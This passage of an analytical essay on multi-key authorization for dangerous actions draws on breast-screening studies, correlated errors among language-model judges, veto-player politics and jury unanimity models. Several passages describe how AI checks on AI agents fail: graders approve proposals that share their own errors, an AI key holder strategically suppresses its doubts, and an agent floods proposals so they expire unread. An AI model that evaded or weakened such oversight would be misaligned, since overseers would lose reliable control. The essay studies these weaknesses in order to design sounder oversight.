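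A two-of-three rule would lower the loss slightly, to about 0.58, because it blocks fewer good updates, but the loss would still be above 0.5. Halving the share of updates that fool everyone would lower the loss to about 0.40 with two or three keys, which is lower than changing the number of keys alone could make it.

The formula also gives a test for adding one more key. The new key is worth having if the first of these quantities is larger than the second:

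- p × (chance that all existing key holders approve a harmful action) × (chance that the new one then refuses it) × (cost of a false approval)
- (1 − p) × (chance that all existing key holders approve a good action) × (chance that the new one then refuses it) × (cost of a false block)

A new key holder's value depends on how often it catches harmful actions that everyone else has approved. In the example with shared errors, a key holder working alone catches 90% of harmful updates. A second catches only 47% of those the first has approved, and a third catches about 5% of those the first two have approved. The third would have to catch more than about 8.5% of them to be worthwhile.

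A less accurate key holder can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one. Suppose a candidate for the third key catches only half of all harmful updates and wrongly blocks a fifth of the good ones, but makes these errors independently of the other two key holders. Adding this candidate would cut the loss from 0.62 to about 0.54, while adding a much more accurate one who shares the others' blind spot would increase the loss.

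Shared errors about good actions have the opposite effect. If two key holders tend to wrongly refuse the same good updates, adding the second blocks few good updates that the first would have approved.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the same idea to layered authorization, in which a proposal must pass several different checks before a dangerous action is taken. They argue that having many checks gives little assurance if the checks share a model, a data source, infrastructure or a mistaken assumption. As the possible consequences grow, they favor stronger authorization "with fewer shared failure modes," while allowing for the harm that delay can do. The principle is qualitative, so a designer can't use it to work out how much any two checks share. Measuring that requires giving both checks the same cases and comparing their errors.

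### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence because many programs outside the United States already have two specialists read each mammogram. In Sweden, both readers must agree before a woman is told that her images show no sign of cancer, so either can prevent this by flagging the images. A missed cancer is a false approval, and flagging a healthy woman is a false block.

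However, a flag is weaker than the vetoes in the grid example because it only sends the case to a discussion. Two radiologists then decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. A false block may therefore take up only a few minutes of their time, though a needless recall also causes worry.

In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022, without seeing the others' conclusions. A flag from any of the three led to a discussion. Because all three read every case, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

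| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI increased the number of cancers found by 4% and reduced recalls by 4%, although there were more flags to discuss. The radiologist and the AI seem to have found different images suspicious. But the researchers had set the AI's flagging threshold so that this pair would find slightly more cancers than two radiologists, so part of the gain came from that choice.

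A third reader added less. Giving the AI a third key alongside two radiologists led to 19 more cancers being found and 1,898 more flags, about 100 flags per cancer. Adding a second radiologist to the AI and one radiologist found only eight more cancers, with 1,030 more flags. Whether a third reader is worthwhile depends on how much time and effort each discussion takes, as the test for another key suggests.

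The study can't show how often all three readers were wrong together, because women whom all three cleared did not have a biopsy. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study, has the same problem, but it also reports how one human reader does alone. The readers together found 115 cancers among 15,356 women. Of these, one radiologist found 88 on average, the AI alone found 102, two radiologists found 105, and a radiologist with the AI found 111.

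These figures allow a rough check for shared errors. An average radiologist missed 27 of the 115 cancers, so if two radiologists erred independently, both would miss about six. Both missed ten. A radiologist and the AI would both miss about three if they erred independently, and they both missed four or five. Both pairs therefore shared more errors than they would by chance, and the excess seems to have been larger for the two radiologists.

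But about fifteen additional cancers that all three readers missed would be enough to make the two pairs' errors equally correlated. That many is plausible, since the German program found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to data cited by Lehnen and colleagues. The evidence is clearer that the AI missed fewer of the known cancers than the average radiologist did, so it could be a better second reader simply because it is more accurate.

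There is also some evidence that people and the AI miss different kinds of cancer. The AI found 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, while an average radiologist found seven. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were a lower-risk type. Four of the 13 cancers that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type, but the numbers are too small to show that radiologists are better at finding it.

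A British study avoids much of the problem of unseen cancers by following women for 39 months after screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared a Google AI system with past readings of 115,973 women's mammograms. A human reader and the AI together detected 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had detected. At four of the five screening services, the second human could see the first one's decision, so some of their shared errors may have come from the second deferring to the first.

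### Who settles a disagreement

A reader with unusual judgment helps only if the people who settle disagreements recognize when that reader is right. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using records from two of Britain's screening centers. They replaced the second human reader with the AI, then asked pairs of specialists to settle the resulting disagreements as they normally would, a step known as arbitration.

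Doctors diagnose interval cancers between screenings, after the program has cleared a woman. In the study, the human and AI pair had flagged 32.4% of these cancers before arbitration, about twice as many as two humans (15.4%). After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The specialists had overruled most of the pair's extra correct warnings.

They often had good reasons. Before arbitration, the human and AI pair wrongly flagged about 12% of women without cancer, and arbitration reduced this to about 3%. Also, in 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had flagged the right woman but failed to mark the cancer correctly. Giving the AI a veto that nobody could overrule would have kept more of the correct warnings, but it would also have meant recalling thousands of healthy women.

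A rule that lets two engineers in a grid control room overrule the checking AI would have a similar weakness. It would remove many false blocks, but the AI's objections would matter least for mistakes that people tend to share.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published in January 2026, reports the newest results from the Swedish MASAI trial, which tested a different use of AI. The AI sorted mammograms by risk, sent each to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this system or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

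Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Interval cancers were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but that difference could be due to chance. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, the AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The AI in this trial decided how many human approvals a case needed and had no veto. The result supports asking for more approvals when the risk is higher. It provides little evidence on whether people and AI make mistakes independently, because the radiologists could see what the AI had marked.

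In another recent British study, GEMINI, the AI acted as an additional reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the AI flagged 1,345 cases for another look, which led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 cancers. That is more than 120 extra reviews for each cancer found, but about 90% of them took no longer than a routine reading, which averages about a minute. An additional key can be worthwhile despite a very high rate of false blocks if each one can be cleared up this quickly.

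Two key holders can also develop the same error over time. When Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system on current mammograms at two services in 2023, without letting it affect care, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the system's threshold using images from 2016, and the images had since changed. They had to adjust the threshold after about two weeks. If both keys had belonged to copies of this system, both copies would have become too cautious at the same time.

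A much larger trial, called EDITH, should provide better evidence. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, describes a plan to enroll 700,000 women at 30 British sites and test whether software can replace the second human reader. The Royal College of Radiologists announced in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that recruitment was about to start.

Even a good result in screening may not carry over to an authorization scheme that faces attackers, because an intruder, unlike a tumor, can study the checking AI and design an attack to fool it.

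### How often language models err together

The evidence suggests that buying models from different suppliers does less to make AI keys independent than a company might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a second set, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did accurate models from different companies with different designs.

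*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its similarity measure accounts for the fact that two accurate models will often agree just because both are right.

Neither result translates directly into the loss formula. When the only answers are "approve" and "refuse," two key holders who are both wrong about a proposal must have given the same answer. The loss depends on how often they are both wrong about the same proposal. Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring this in a test where models graded other models' answers. The graders gave weaker models too much credit because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A checking AI could approve an agent's bad proposal in the same way.

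Later studies measured how often judges err on the same items. They use a correlation, written φ, that is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when the two always err on the same items. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average correlation of 0.39, so the formula gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the mistakes on those items, the judges reported a contradiction where the correct answer had none. A unanimity rule would not have protected against that shared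 tendency.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among Google's Gemini models, with average correlations of 0.42 and 0.40. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges. Adding five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, raised that figure to 3.83. These weaker models helped because they made different mistakes, but the most varied panel did not always have the most accurate majority vote.

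Changing the type of AI may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions, and found that errors were correlated between the two types too. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study could not establish why, but all the judges might read instructions too literally or share assumptions from their training data.

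Some apparent errors might also reflect disagreement among the people who wrote the answer key. If the key is wrong on an item, every judge who answers it correctly will appear to make the same mistake. This problem probably gets worse as models improve, because faulty items make up a larger share of their remaining errors. The measured correlations may therefore be somewhat too high for the best models.

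The highest error correlations come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the figures are not directly comparable. Forecasters who reason differently can also make the same error when an event surprises everyone.

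### What a human key adds to an AI key

People and AI systems often do no better together than apart, though it seems that they should if they make different mistakes. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that human and AI combinations did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, cite a 2024 meta-analysis to warn that the gain over people alone shrinks when people accept an AI's output without checking it.

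*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that groups of three people chose the right answer 62.5% of the time and an AI model did so 65.3% of the time. Picking the correct answer whenever either the group or the AI had it would have raised accuracy to 78%. But AI help changed people's accuracy by only a few points, sometimes for the worse, and methods for choosing between the human and AI answers added little.

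A scheme with two keys avoids part of this difficulty. Combining two answers well requires knowing which one to trust, but a unanimity rule doesn't, because it stops the action whenever either key holder refuses. A person and an AI who work badly as a team could therefore still be a good pair of veto holders, if each judges the proposal separately and false blocks do little enough harm.

The same study also compared human and AI pairs with a pair of AI models on the same items, which few others have done. The errors of the human groups and the AI models had a correlation of 0.41, while those of two models from different companies, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60. Both members of a human and AI pair were wrong on 21% or 22% of items, compared with 25% for the two models, which is a small advantage for the human and AI pairs.

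The gap could matter more when each key holder is fairly accurate. In the example of the grid's software updates, a correlation of 0.41 between two key holders would give an expected loss of about 0.57, and a correlation of 0.60 would give 0.74. The earlier assumption that 5% of harmful updates fool everyone corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. But the correlations of 0.41 and 0.60 come from hard questions that the people and the models got wrong more than a third of the time, while the key holders in the example miss only a tenth of harmful updates. Nobody knows whether the correlations would be the same for key holders that accurate.

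People and AI systems don't err independently, either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that their forecasting errors were positively correlated, quite strongly in one set of questions. Changing the models' instructions to make them err differently, for example by asking for contrarian reasoning, turned the correlation negative in only one of twelve combinations of instructions and tasks. A designer probably can't make a second AI independent just by telling it to be skeptical.

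### The least correlated pair

Of the three pairs, two leading AI models probably share the most errors. Their errors are strongly correlated even when different companies build them, and in the one direct comparison they shared more errors with each other than with people. A designer who is limited to two keys and wants to avoid shared errors should therefore usually give one to a person and one to an AI, rather than both to AI systems.

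It is still unclear whether a human and an AI share fewer errors than two humans do. Breast screening studies suggest that they do, but the German study could not count the cancers everyone missed, and in the British one most second readers knew what the first had decided. Human forecasters seem to share relatively few errors, but that evidence comes from different questions. The answer probably also depends on which two humans are compared. Two engineers who trained together and read the same screen may share more errors than an engineer and a supplier's technician who has seen the software's test results.

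A person can also lose their independence from an AI if the AI prepares the information they rely on. An engineer who reads only the checking system's summary of the alarm log will share that system's errors, however carefully they consider each approval.

No study cited here measures all three pairs on the same decisions to approve or refuse dangerous actions. Most of the studies report one correlation for all errors, but a designer needs separate figures for harmful actions that both key holders approve and good actions that both refuse. Data are also lacking on decisions made under time pressure and on attackers who tailor a proposal to fool both key holders.

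An operator could collect some of this evidence before choosing a scheme by showing 200 harmful proposals to each candidate separately and counting how many each pair both approve. If each candidate approves 10% and they err independently, a pair should both approve about two proposals. If they share errors as in the example, the number should be about ten. The operator would also need to include good proposals, because a candidate who refuses everything would make no errors on the harmful ones.

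## What does a blocked decision cost?

A key holder who refused every proposal would never let a harmful one through, but the scheme could never act. In the last section's example, blocking a good software update caused a loss of only 1 unit, because the old software just ran for another day. The loss can be much larger if a block lasts for months or the situation gets worse in the meantime. Governments have a long record of such blocks, because many can't change a law until several parties or chambers agree.

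### When disagreement prevents reform

Veto players theory predicts that a government whose parties disagree more will pass fewer important laws. Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested this on 75 significant laws about working time and conditions in 15 Western European countries between 1981 and 1991, and found that governments with a wider range of ideologies did pass fewer. But that is an average of only five laws per country, and the result was statistically significant for just one kind of government, as Angelova, Bäck and colleagues point out in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (2017).

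Their own test was much larger. They went through more than 1,000 country reports, mostly from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, and recorded about 5,600 reforms of social, labor, tax and economic policy in 13 Western European countries between about 1985 and 2005. The average country introduced almost 18 reforms a year. Across all types of government, ideological distance made no measurable difference.

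It did matter in governments that needed every member party's votes to pass a law. Suppose two parties with 30 and 25 seats govern together in a parliament of 100. If either refuses to support a law, the other cannot pass it alone. Political scientists call such a government a minimal winning cabinet. If the governing parties have 40, 15 and 10 seats, the two largest can pass a law without the smallest. A government with only 45 seats needs votes from the opposition even when all its members agree.

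In minimal winning cabinets, the consent of every governing party was necessary and sufficient to pass a law. The predicted number of reforms in these cabinets fell from about 21 a year when the distance between the parties was smallest to 14 when it was largest. In the other cabinets, distance had no clear effect.

These results cast doubt on Tsebelis's view that any governing party can veto a policy by threatening to leave. A small party that the others don't need has little to threaten them with, and it would lose its own ministries if it resigned.

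A listed veto that people can bypass won't cause gridlock, but it won't prevent a false approval either. If a scheme with many listed vetoes never seems to delay anyone, its designer should check whether people are bypassing the vetoes.

Angelova and colleagues counted reforms without judging them. Seven fewer a year could mean seven missed improvements or seven avoided mistakes.

### Four governments in a financial crisis

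In July 1997 Thailand ran out of the reserves it had been using to prop up its currency, the baht, and let it fall. Investors soon pulled money out of neighboring countries too. *Institutions and Investors* (MacIntyre, 2001) tries to explain why some of these countries suffered much more than others.

MacIntyre argues that investors fear governments that cannot change a failing policy because too many parties have to agree, and governments that can change any policy overnight, because nobody can rely on their promises. He calls these problems rigidity and volatility, and finds both in the four countries he compares.

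| Country | Who held a veto | Credit rating in 1996, out of 100 | Policy during the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | At least six coalition parties | 77 | Announced reforms, then blocked them |
| Philippines | The president and both houses of Congress | 62 | Slow but fairly steady |
| Malaysia | The ruling party's leadership | 80 | Repeated reversals |
| Indonesia | President Suharto | 71 | Strong measures, soon undone |

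Any party in Thailand's coalition could threaten to bring down the government. In March 1997, the finance minister and the head of the central bank gave the ten weakest finance companies sixty days to raise more capital. Senior members of the government had stakes in some of these companies and prevented any action against them. In June a new finance minister suspended sixteen companies and gave them thirty days to arrange mergers, but the coalition's second-largest party blocked that as well.

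Meanwhile, the central bank kept lending to the sixteen companies so that they wouldn't collapse. By late July, it had lent them 430 billion baht, about a tenth of the country's annual output. In October, the government extended the companies' deadline without setting a new date. The prime minister resigned about three weeks later.

In Indonesia, Suharto needed nobody's agreement. His government quickly tightened the money supply and postponed costly construction projects, and after signing an agreement with the International Monetary Fund it began closing sixteen banks. Then Suharto approved fifteen projects that the government had just postponed or put under review. His second son, who had lost his bank in the closures, announced that he had taken over another. The central bank, which had been keeping banks short of money, began lending them vast sums. Investors could not predict what would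 come next, and the economy shrank by 13% in 1998.

Malaysia's ruling party could also act quickly, but its two most powerful leaders wanted opposite policies. Prime Minister Mahathir first defended big building projects and attacked foreign speculators. In December 1997 Anwar, the finance minister, announced an 18% budget cut, and interest rates rose in the following months. Mahathir then forced out Anwar's allies, loosened policy again and ended free exchange of the currency. One businessman complained that the reversals made risk impossible to quantify.

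President Ramos of the Philippines had to bargain more. Congress missed several target dates for a tax reform before passing it in December 1997. The Supreme Court overturned a law deregulating the oil industry that November, and agreement on a replacement took until early 1998. But Ramos could order a 25% cut in departments' non-staff spending, and the central bank could tighten the rules for banks without a new law. Policy kept moving in roughly the same direction. Of the four countries, the Philippines lost the least investment, and only its credit rating held steady.

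MacIntyre concludes that the risk policy poses to investors follows a U-shaped curve as the number of veto players grows. The risk is high with one veto player, falls with a few, and rises again when there are so many that the government can't respond to events.

Four countries are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and MacIntyre accepts that "nothing can be strongly demonstrated here." The Philippines had the worst credit rating before the crisis, which supports the argument, but its companies had also built up less short-term foreign debt than Thailand's. Indonesia was a dictatorship whose president was protecting his family's businesses, so it differed from the other countries in more than its number of vetoes.

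The Thai count is also open to question. The coalition parties barely differed in ideology, so they might count as little more than one player under Tsebelis's absorption rule. MacIntyre counts them separately because they were competing for public money, and each could gain by holding out. If he is right, people who want much the same policy can still cause gridlock by demanding something in return for their consent.

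*Political Institutions and Economic Performance* (Hicken, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2005) tested the U-shape on 44 developing countries by comparing each one's growth before and after the crisis. By one standard measure of vetoes, countries with a middling number recovered best from a fall in their currency, and by another they recovered worst. The U-shape therefore remains plausible but lacks firm support. A more consistent result was that countries recovered better when their leaders depended on the support of a larger part of the population.

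### How veto holders adapt

Thailand's governments did not last long, so a party that gave way had little reason to expect the favor back. Scartascini, Stein and Tommasi (2008) argue in *Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability* that veto players who deal with one another repeatedly can adapt much better. A party may accept a change that hurts it today if it trusts the others to make up for it later.

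In the paper's model, v of a country's N parties govern in each period, and each of them holds a veto. One of them proposes how to divide a budget of 1. Chance decides whose supporters need the money most, and every party gains α if the whole budget goes to those supporters. A selfish proposer would keep nearly everything, and the other governing parties would accept because a refusal leaves them with nothing. But the parties can do better over time if they always send the money where it is needed and stop cooperating for good if a selfish budget ever passes.

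To pass a selfish budget, the proposer has to win over every other veto player, and each will demand enough to make up for the cooperation they would lose. More veto players therefore make cheating more expensive. If δ is how much parties value the next period relative to this one, cooperation can last when:

δ ÷ (1 − δ) × (N − 1) ÷ N ≥ (1 − α) ÷ (α × v)

Suppose there are five parties and α is 0.25. A proposer who needs nobody else's consent will cooperate only if δ is at least 0.79. With three veto players, a δ of 0.56 is enough, so cooperation can survive among parties that care less about the future.

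Scartascini and colleagues also compared about 130 countries, using ratings largely from surveys. In five of six statistical tests, countries with more vetoes were better at adapting their policies. But this link was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for stable parties, independent courts and long-serving cabinets, which they treat as signs of cooperation. Vetoes may do little harm in countries with these advantages, but the data don't show that they help. In the 22 countries with the fewest signs of cooperation, those with more stable policies were worse at adapting them, as veto players theory predicts.

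Key holders in a control room also deal with one another repeatedly. The head of security might accept a looser filter this month if the engineer accepts a stricter one during the next software update. But trading favors would be dangerous when they have to decide whether an attack is real, because the head of security might act to repay the engineer instead of relying on the evidence in the alarm log.

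A reformer can also win approval by compensating the people who would lose. *How Reform Happens* (Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer, 2026) covers 3,590 attempts to reform business regulation in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022. About 71% of the attempts eventually succeeded.

Reforms that needed fewer approvals did better. About six technological reforms, such as letting companies file taxes online, succeeded for each one that failed, compared with about two for legal and administrative reforms. A single branch of government could also contain more than one veto. The executive branch blocked 23% of the tax reforms it proposed, because a finance ministry often needs a separate tax authority to put a reform into effect.

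In Djankov and colleagues' model, an approver is more likely to reject a reform that leaves more losers uncompensated. Suppose a reform has so many losers that each approver has a 20% chance of rejecting it. It would pass one approver 80% of the time and three approvers 51% of the time. If the reformer compensated half the losers, each approver's chance of rejection would fall to 10%, and the reform would pass all three 73% of the time.

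Richer countries completed 84% of their reforms and poorer ones 51%. This is the opposite of what the economist Mancur Olson's argument would lead one to expect, since he held that groups able to block change multiply as countries grow rich. Djankov and colleagues suggest that rich countries are better at compensating people who lose from a reform, though they cannot separate this effect from other things that make reform easier.

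These figures probably understate gridlock. They include only announced reforms, so they miss any that someone dropped earlier because a veto seemed certain. They also count a reform as a success however long it took. Togo needed three years to pass a law on mediating business disputes. A grid operator that logged only approvals and refusals would have the same gaps, so it should also log delays and withdrawn proposals.

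### Poland's liberum veto

Poland-Lithuania went further than any of these countries. Under the liberum veto, a single deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could end a session and cancel every law the session had passed.

The Sejm had long tried to decide unanimously, and deputies usually managed to persuade the last objectors. In 1652, a deputy named Władysław Siciński objected to extending a session past its time limit, and the others accepted that his objection ended it. The historian Jacek Jędruch counted 53 sessions that passed no laws, out of about 150 between 1573 and 1763, and attributed 32 of these failures to the liberum veto. The last decades were the worst, with only the Sejm of 1736 passing any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763.

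Historians disagree about whether to blame the rule or the foreign powers that bribed deputies to use it. The Sejm had worked for decades while seeking unanimity, which suggests the rule alone did not ruin it. But bribing one deputy would have achieved little if a majority could outvote him. Russia evidently thought the rule mattered, because in 1768 it made itself guarantor of laws that preserved the veto.

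The liberum veto did more damage than an ordinary unanimity rule because a deputy who disliked one tax could also void every other law of the session. The equivalent would be the head of security refusing to disconnect one substation and thereby cancelling every other command the control room had approved that night. A scheme can avoid this by limiting each refusal to a single action.

The Sejm could avoid the veto by meeting as a confederation, a sworn association of nobles that decided by majority. A confederated Sejm abolished the liberum veto in the constitution of May 3, 1791, but Poland's neighbors had taken the rest of its territory by 1795.

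### Choosing the default

When members of the Thai government blocked the plan for the finance companies, the central bank kept lending and the losses grew. The harm from a blocked decision depends on what happens by default in the meantime, and on how often the scheme falls back on that default.

Suppose each of three key holders has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes, independently of the others. All three answer in time in 73% of cases, and at least two do in 97%. A unanimity rule would therefore leave the default in place in more than a quarter of cases because somebody didn't answer in time.

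A blocked decision is usually tolerable when the action is firing a weapon, because an unfired weapon does no damage and a shot can't be taken back. In most cases, wrongly holding fire is safer than wrongly firing, but there are exceptions, such as when an air defense unit has ninety seconds to protect a hospital.

But when an attacker is inside the grid, leaving the attacker connected does 4 units more harm than disconnecting the substation, by the earlier figures. Missed answers alone would then add about 1.1 units of harm per attack under unanimity, but only about 0.1 under a two-of-three rule.

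The operator could also reverse the default and disconnect the substation whenever nobody answers. Disconnecting is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack is above 20%, so this makes sense only if more than 20% of unanswered alarms are real. Otherwise, the substation should stay connected by default, even though this is the worse choice during a real attack.

An attacker who can jam the phones could exploit either default. If silence keeps the substation connected, jamming gives the attacker more time inside it. If silence disconnects it, the attacker can black out the hospital by setting off a false alarm.

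### Deadlines

A deadline limits how long a scheme waits before the default takes effect, but it also helps anyone who prefers the default. Siciński did not have to persuade anyone, since the session would end if it ran out of time. Similarly, a key holder who opposes a disconnection but does not want the blame for refusing it can simply not answer the phone. The operator could discourage this by recording a missed call as a refusal and asking for a reason the next day.

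If silence counts as approval, harmful actions can go through unread. An AI agent might propose something while the engineer is dealing with another emergency, or send so many proposals that some expire before anyone reads them. Silence should therefore count as approval only for actions that are easy to undo.

If the deadline is too short, people approve or refuse without checking, but if it is too long, an attacker may finish before it expires. The operator could set it by estimating how quickly the harm from waiting grows, allowing more time for a suspicious login than for commands that are already reaching the transformers.

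Thailand's deadlines failed for another reason. When a finance company missed one, somebody in the government still had to close the company, and the same parties could block that decision. Software can apply the default outcome automatically at the deadline, but this does not help if a single key holder can keep extending it.

### Acting first and confirming later

A scheme can also let one key holder act alone for a short time and require the others to approve anything longer. Suppose the engineer may disconnect the substation alone for thirty minutes. If a needless outage that short does 0.1 units of harm, and the disconnection would still prevent the full 4 units of damage from a real attacker, disconnecting is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 2.4%. A longer disconnection requires a 20% chance, so the engineer can act briefly on a fairly weak suspicion while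 the others examine the evidence.

An engineer could abuse the temporary disconnection by renewing it every thirty minutes, keeping a district without power all night. To prevent this, the scheme could allow only one temporary disconnection per alarm and require a second key for any extension.

The others may also confirm the action too easily. Once the power is off and nothing terrible has happened, approving another hour can feel safer than reconnecting a substation that might contain an intruder. Asking them to decide as if the power were still on might help, though they would know it was off.

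If nobody confirms the action, it has to end somehow, but automatic reconnection after half an hour lets an attacker who knows the rule wait and then continue. The operator could use that time to block outside connections to the substation, so that restoring power does not also restore the attacker's access.

Temporary action is useful only if people can reverse it. For an irreversible action such as firing a missile, the temporary step would have to be something like moving a crew into position while waiting for confirmation, and even that could alarm an opponent.

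### Easier to stop than to start

Ramos could cut spending alone but needed Congress to spend more than the approved budget. Many safety rules have a similar asymmetry. For example, a company might let any one of three key holders halt an AI agent but require two of them to restart it. This works well if the agent writes reports, because reports can wait until morning.

A scheme can become as volatile as the Indonesian government was unless one action requires more approvals than its reverse. If any key holder can both connect and disconnect the substation, an engineer and a head of security who disagree can keep reversing each other's orders.

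But making the agent easy to stop gives a frightened or malicious key holder a lot of power. If one key can stop the agent and restarting it takes all three, the person who stopped it can also keep it stopped. A two-of-three rule for restarting lets the other two overrule that person, who could still stop the agent again a minute later. To prevent this, the company could suspend an overruled key holder's right to stop the agent for a few hours, unless new evidence appears.

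It isn't always clear which command counts as stopping. Disconnecting a substation stops an intruder but also cuts off a hospital's power. Halting an AI agent halfway through restoring power after a blackout could leave the grid in a worse state than letting it finish. Before deciding which command should need fewer keys, the operator should work out which state would do less harm if the key holders couldn't agree to change it until morning.

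## Do key holders judge separately, defer or collude?

A grid operator could choose the right number of keys and the right default and still get only one real judgment per decision. The head of security might approve whatever the engineer has approved, or the two might agree beforehand to refuse everything. A unanimity rule can give even honest and careful key holders a reason to set their own doubts aside.

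### Why an honest juror might ignore doubts

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring a unanimous jury can make innocent defendants more likely to be convicted if jurors think about when their votes matter. This can happen even though the rule lets one doubtful juror prevent a conviction.

Suppose three jurors each study the evidence privately and reach the right conclusion 70% of the time. Half of all defendants are guilty, conviction requires a unanimous vote, and every juror wants to convict whenever guilt is more likely than innocence. One juror believes the defendant is innocent, but that juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other two vote guilty. The juror can therefore assume that the other two think the defendant is guilty. One of their opinions cancels out the juror's own, and the other makes guilt 70% likely. So the juror votes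 guilty despite private doubts.

If every doubtful juror always did this, a guilty vote would reveal nothing and the argument would collapse. In the model, doubtful jurors instead vote guilty only some of the time. Let s be how often they do so and n the size of the jury. The value of s settles where a doubtful juror has no reason to prefer either vote:

0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3s)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7s)ⁿ⁻¹

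The left side is the chance, when the defendant is guilty, that one juror has doubts and all the others vote guilty, and the right side is the same chance when the defendant is innocent. Solving the equation gives an s of 31% for a jury of three and 65% for a jury of six. The next table compares this strategic voting with sincere voting, in which jurors vote for what they believe.

| Jury and rule | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
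|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3, sincere | 22% | 22% |
| 3 of 3, sincere | 3% | 66% |
| 3 of 3, strategic | 14% | 50% |
| 4 of 6, sincere | 7% | 26% |
| 6 of 6, sincere | 0.1% | 88% |
| 6 of 6, strategic | 19% | 48% |

With six strategic jurors, a unanimity rule convicts more than twice as many innocent people as a four-of-six rule, and it also acquits more guilty people. Adding jurors under unanimity makes wrongful convictions more common, because jurors with doubts defer to the guilty votes they assume the others have cast, and a larger jury means more of those assumed votes.

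Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Participants had to guess which of two jars the experimenters were using, after each privately saw one ball drawn from that jar. Under unanimity, many suppressed their doubts roughly as the theory predicts, voting for the equivalent of a conviction even when their own ball was evidence against it. But the groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory's most striking prediction.

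Whether a key holder should defer also depends on the stakes. In the earlier example of grid software updates, harmful updates were rare but did 1,000 times as much harm as a needless block. Suppose one of three key holders has doubts and assumes that the other two approve. If key holders err independently, refusing prevents about twice as much harm on average as it causes, so the doubtful key holder should still refuse. With four keys, refusing causes almost five times as much harm as it prevents, so the doubtful key holder should approve. Three keys also minimized the expected loss. Under these assumptions, honest key holders have a reason to suppress their doubts only when the scheme has more keys than the decision justifies.

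An AI key holder that knows the rule and the number of keys might follow this reasoning more consistently than people do in laboratory experiments. It could then refuse less often as the operator adds key holders, even if its ability to spot a bad update stays the same.

Discussion should help, because jurors who tell each other what they saw don't have to infer it from how the others might vote. But a juror who expects the others to be too cautious or too eager has a reason to withhold information. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen doubts that unanimity encourages discussion as effectively as some people had thought.

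### Guards who rely on one another

Key holders can also check less carefully when others are checking the same thing. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make the sites less secure. One of his reasons was social shirking, in which each guard becomes less watchful because colleagues are also on duty.

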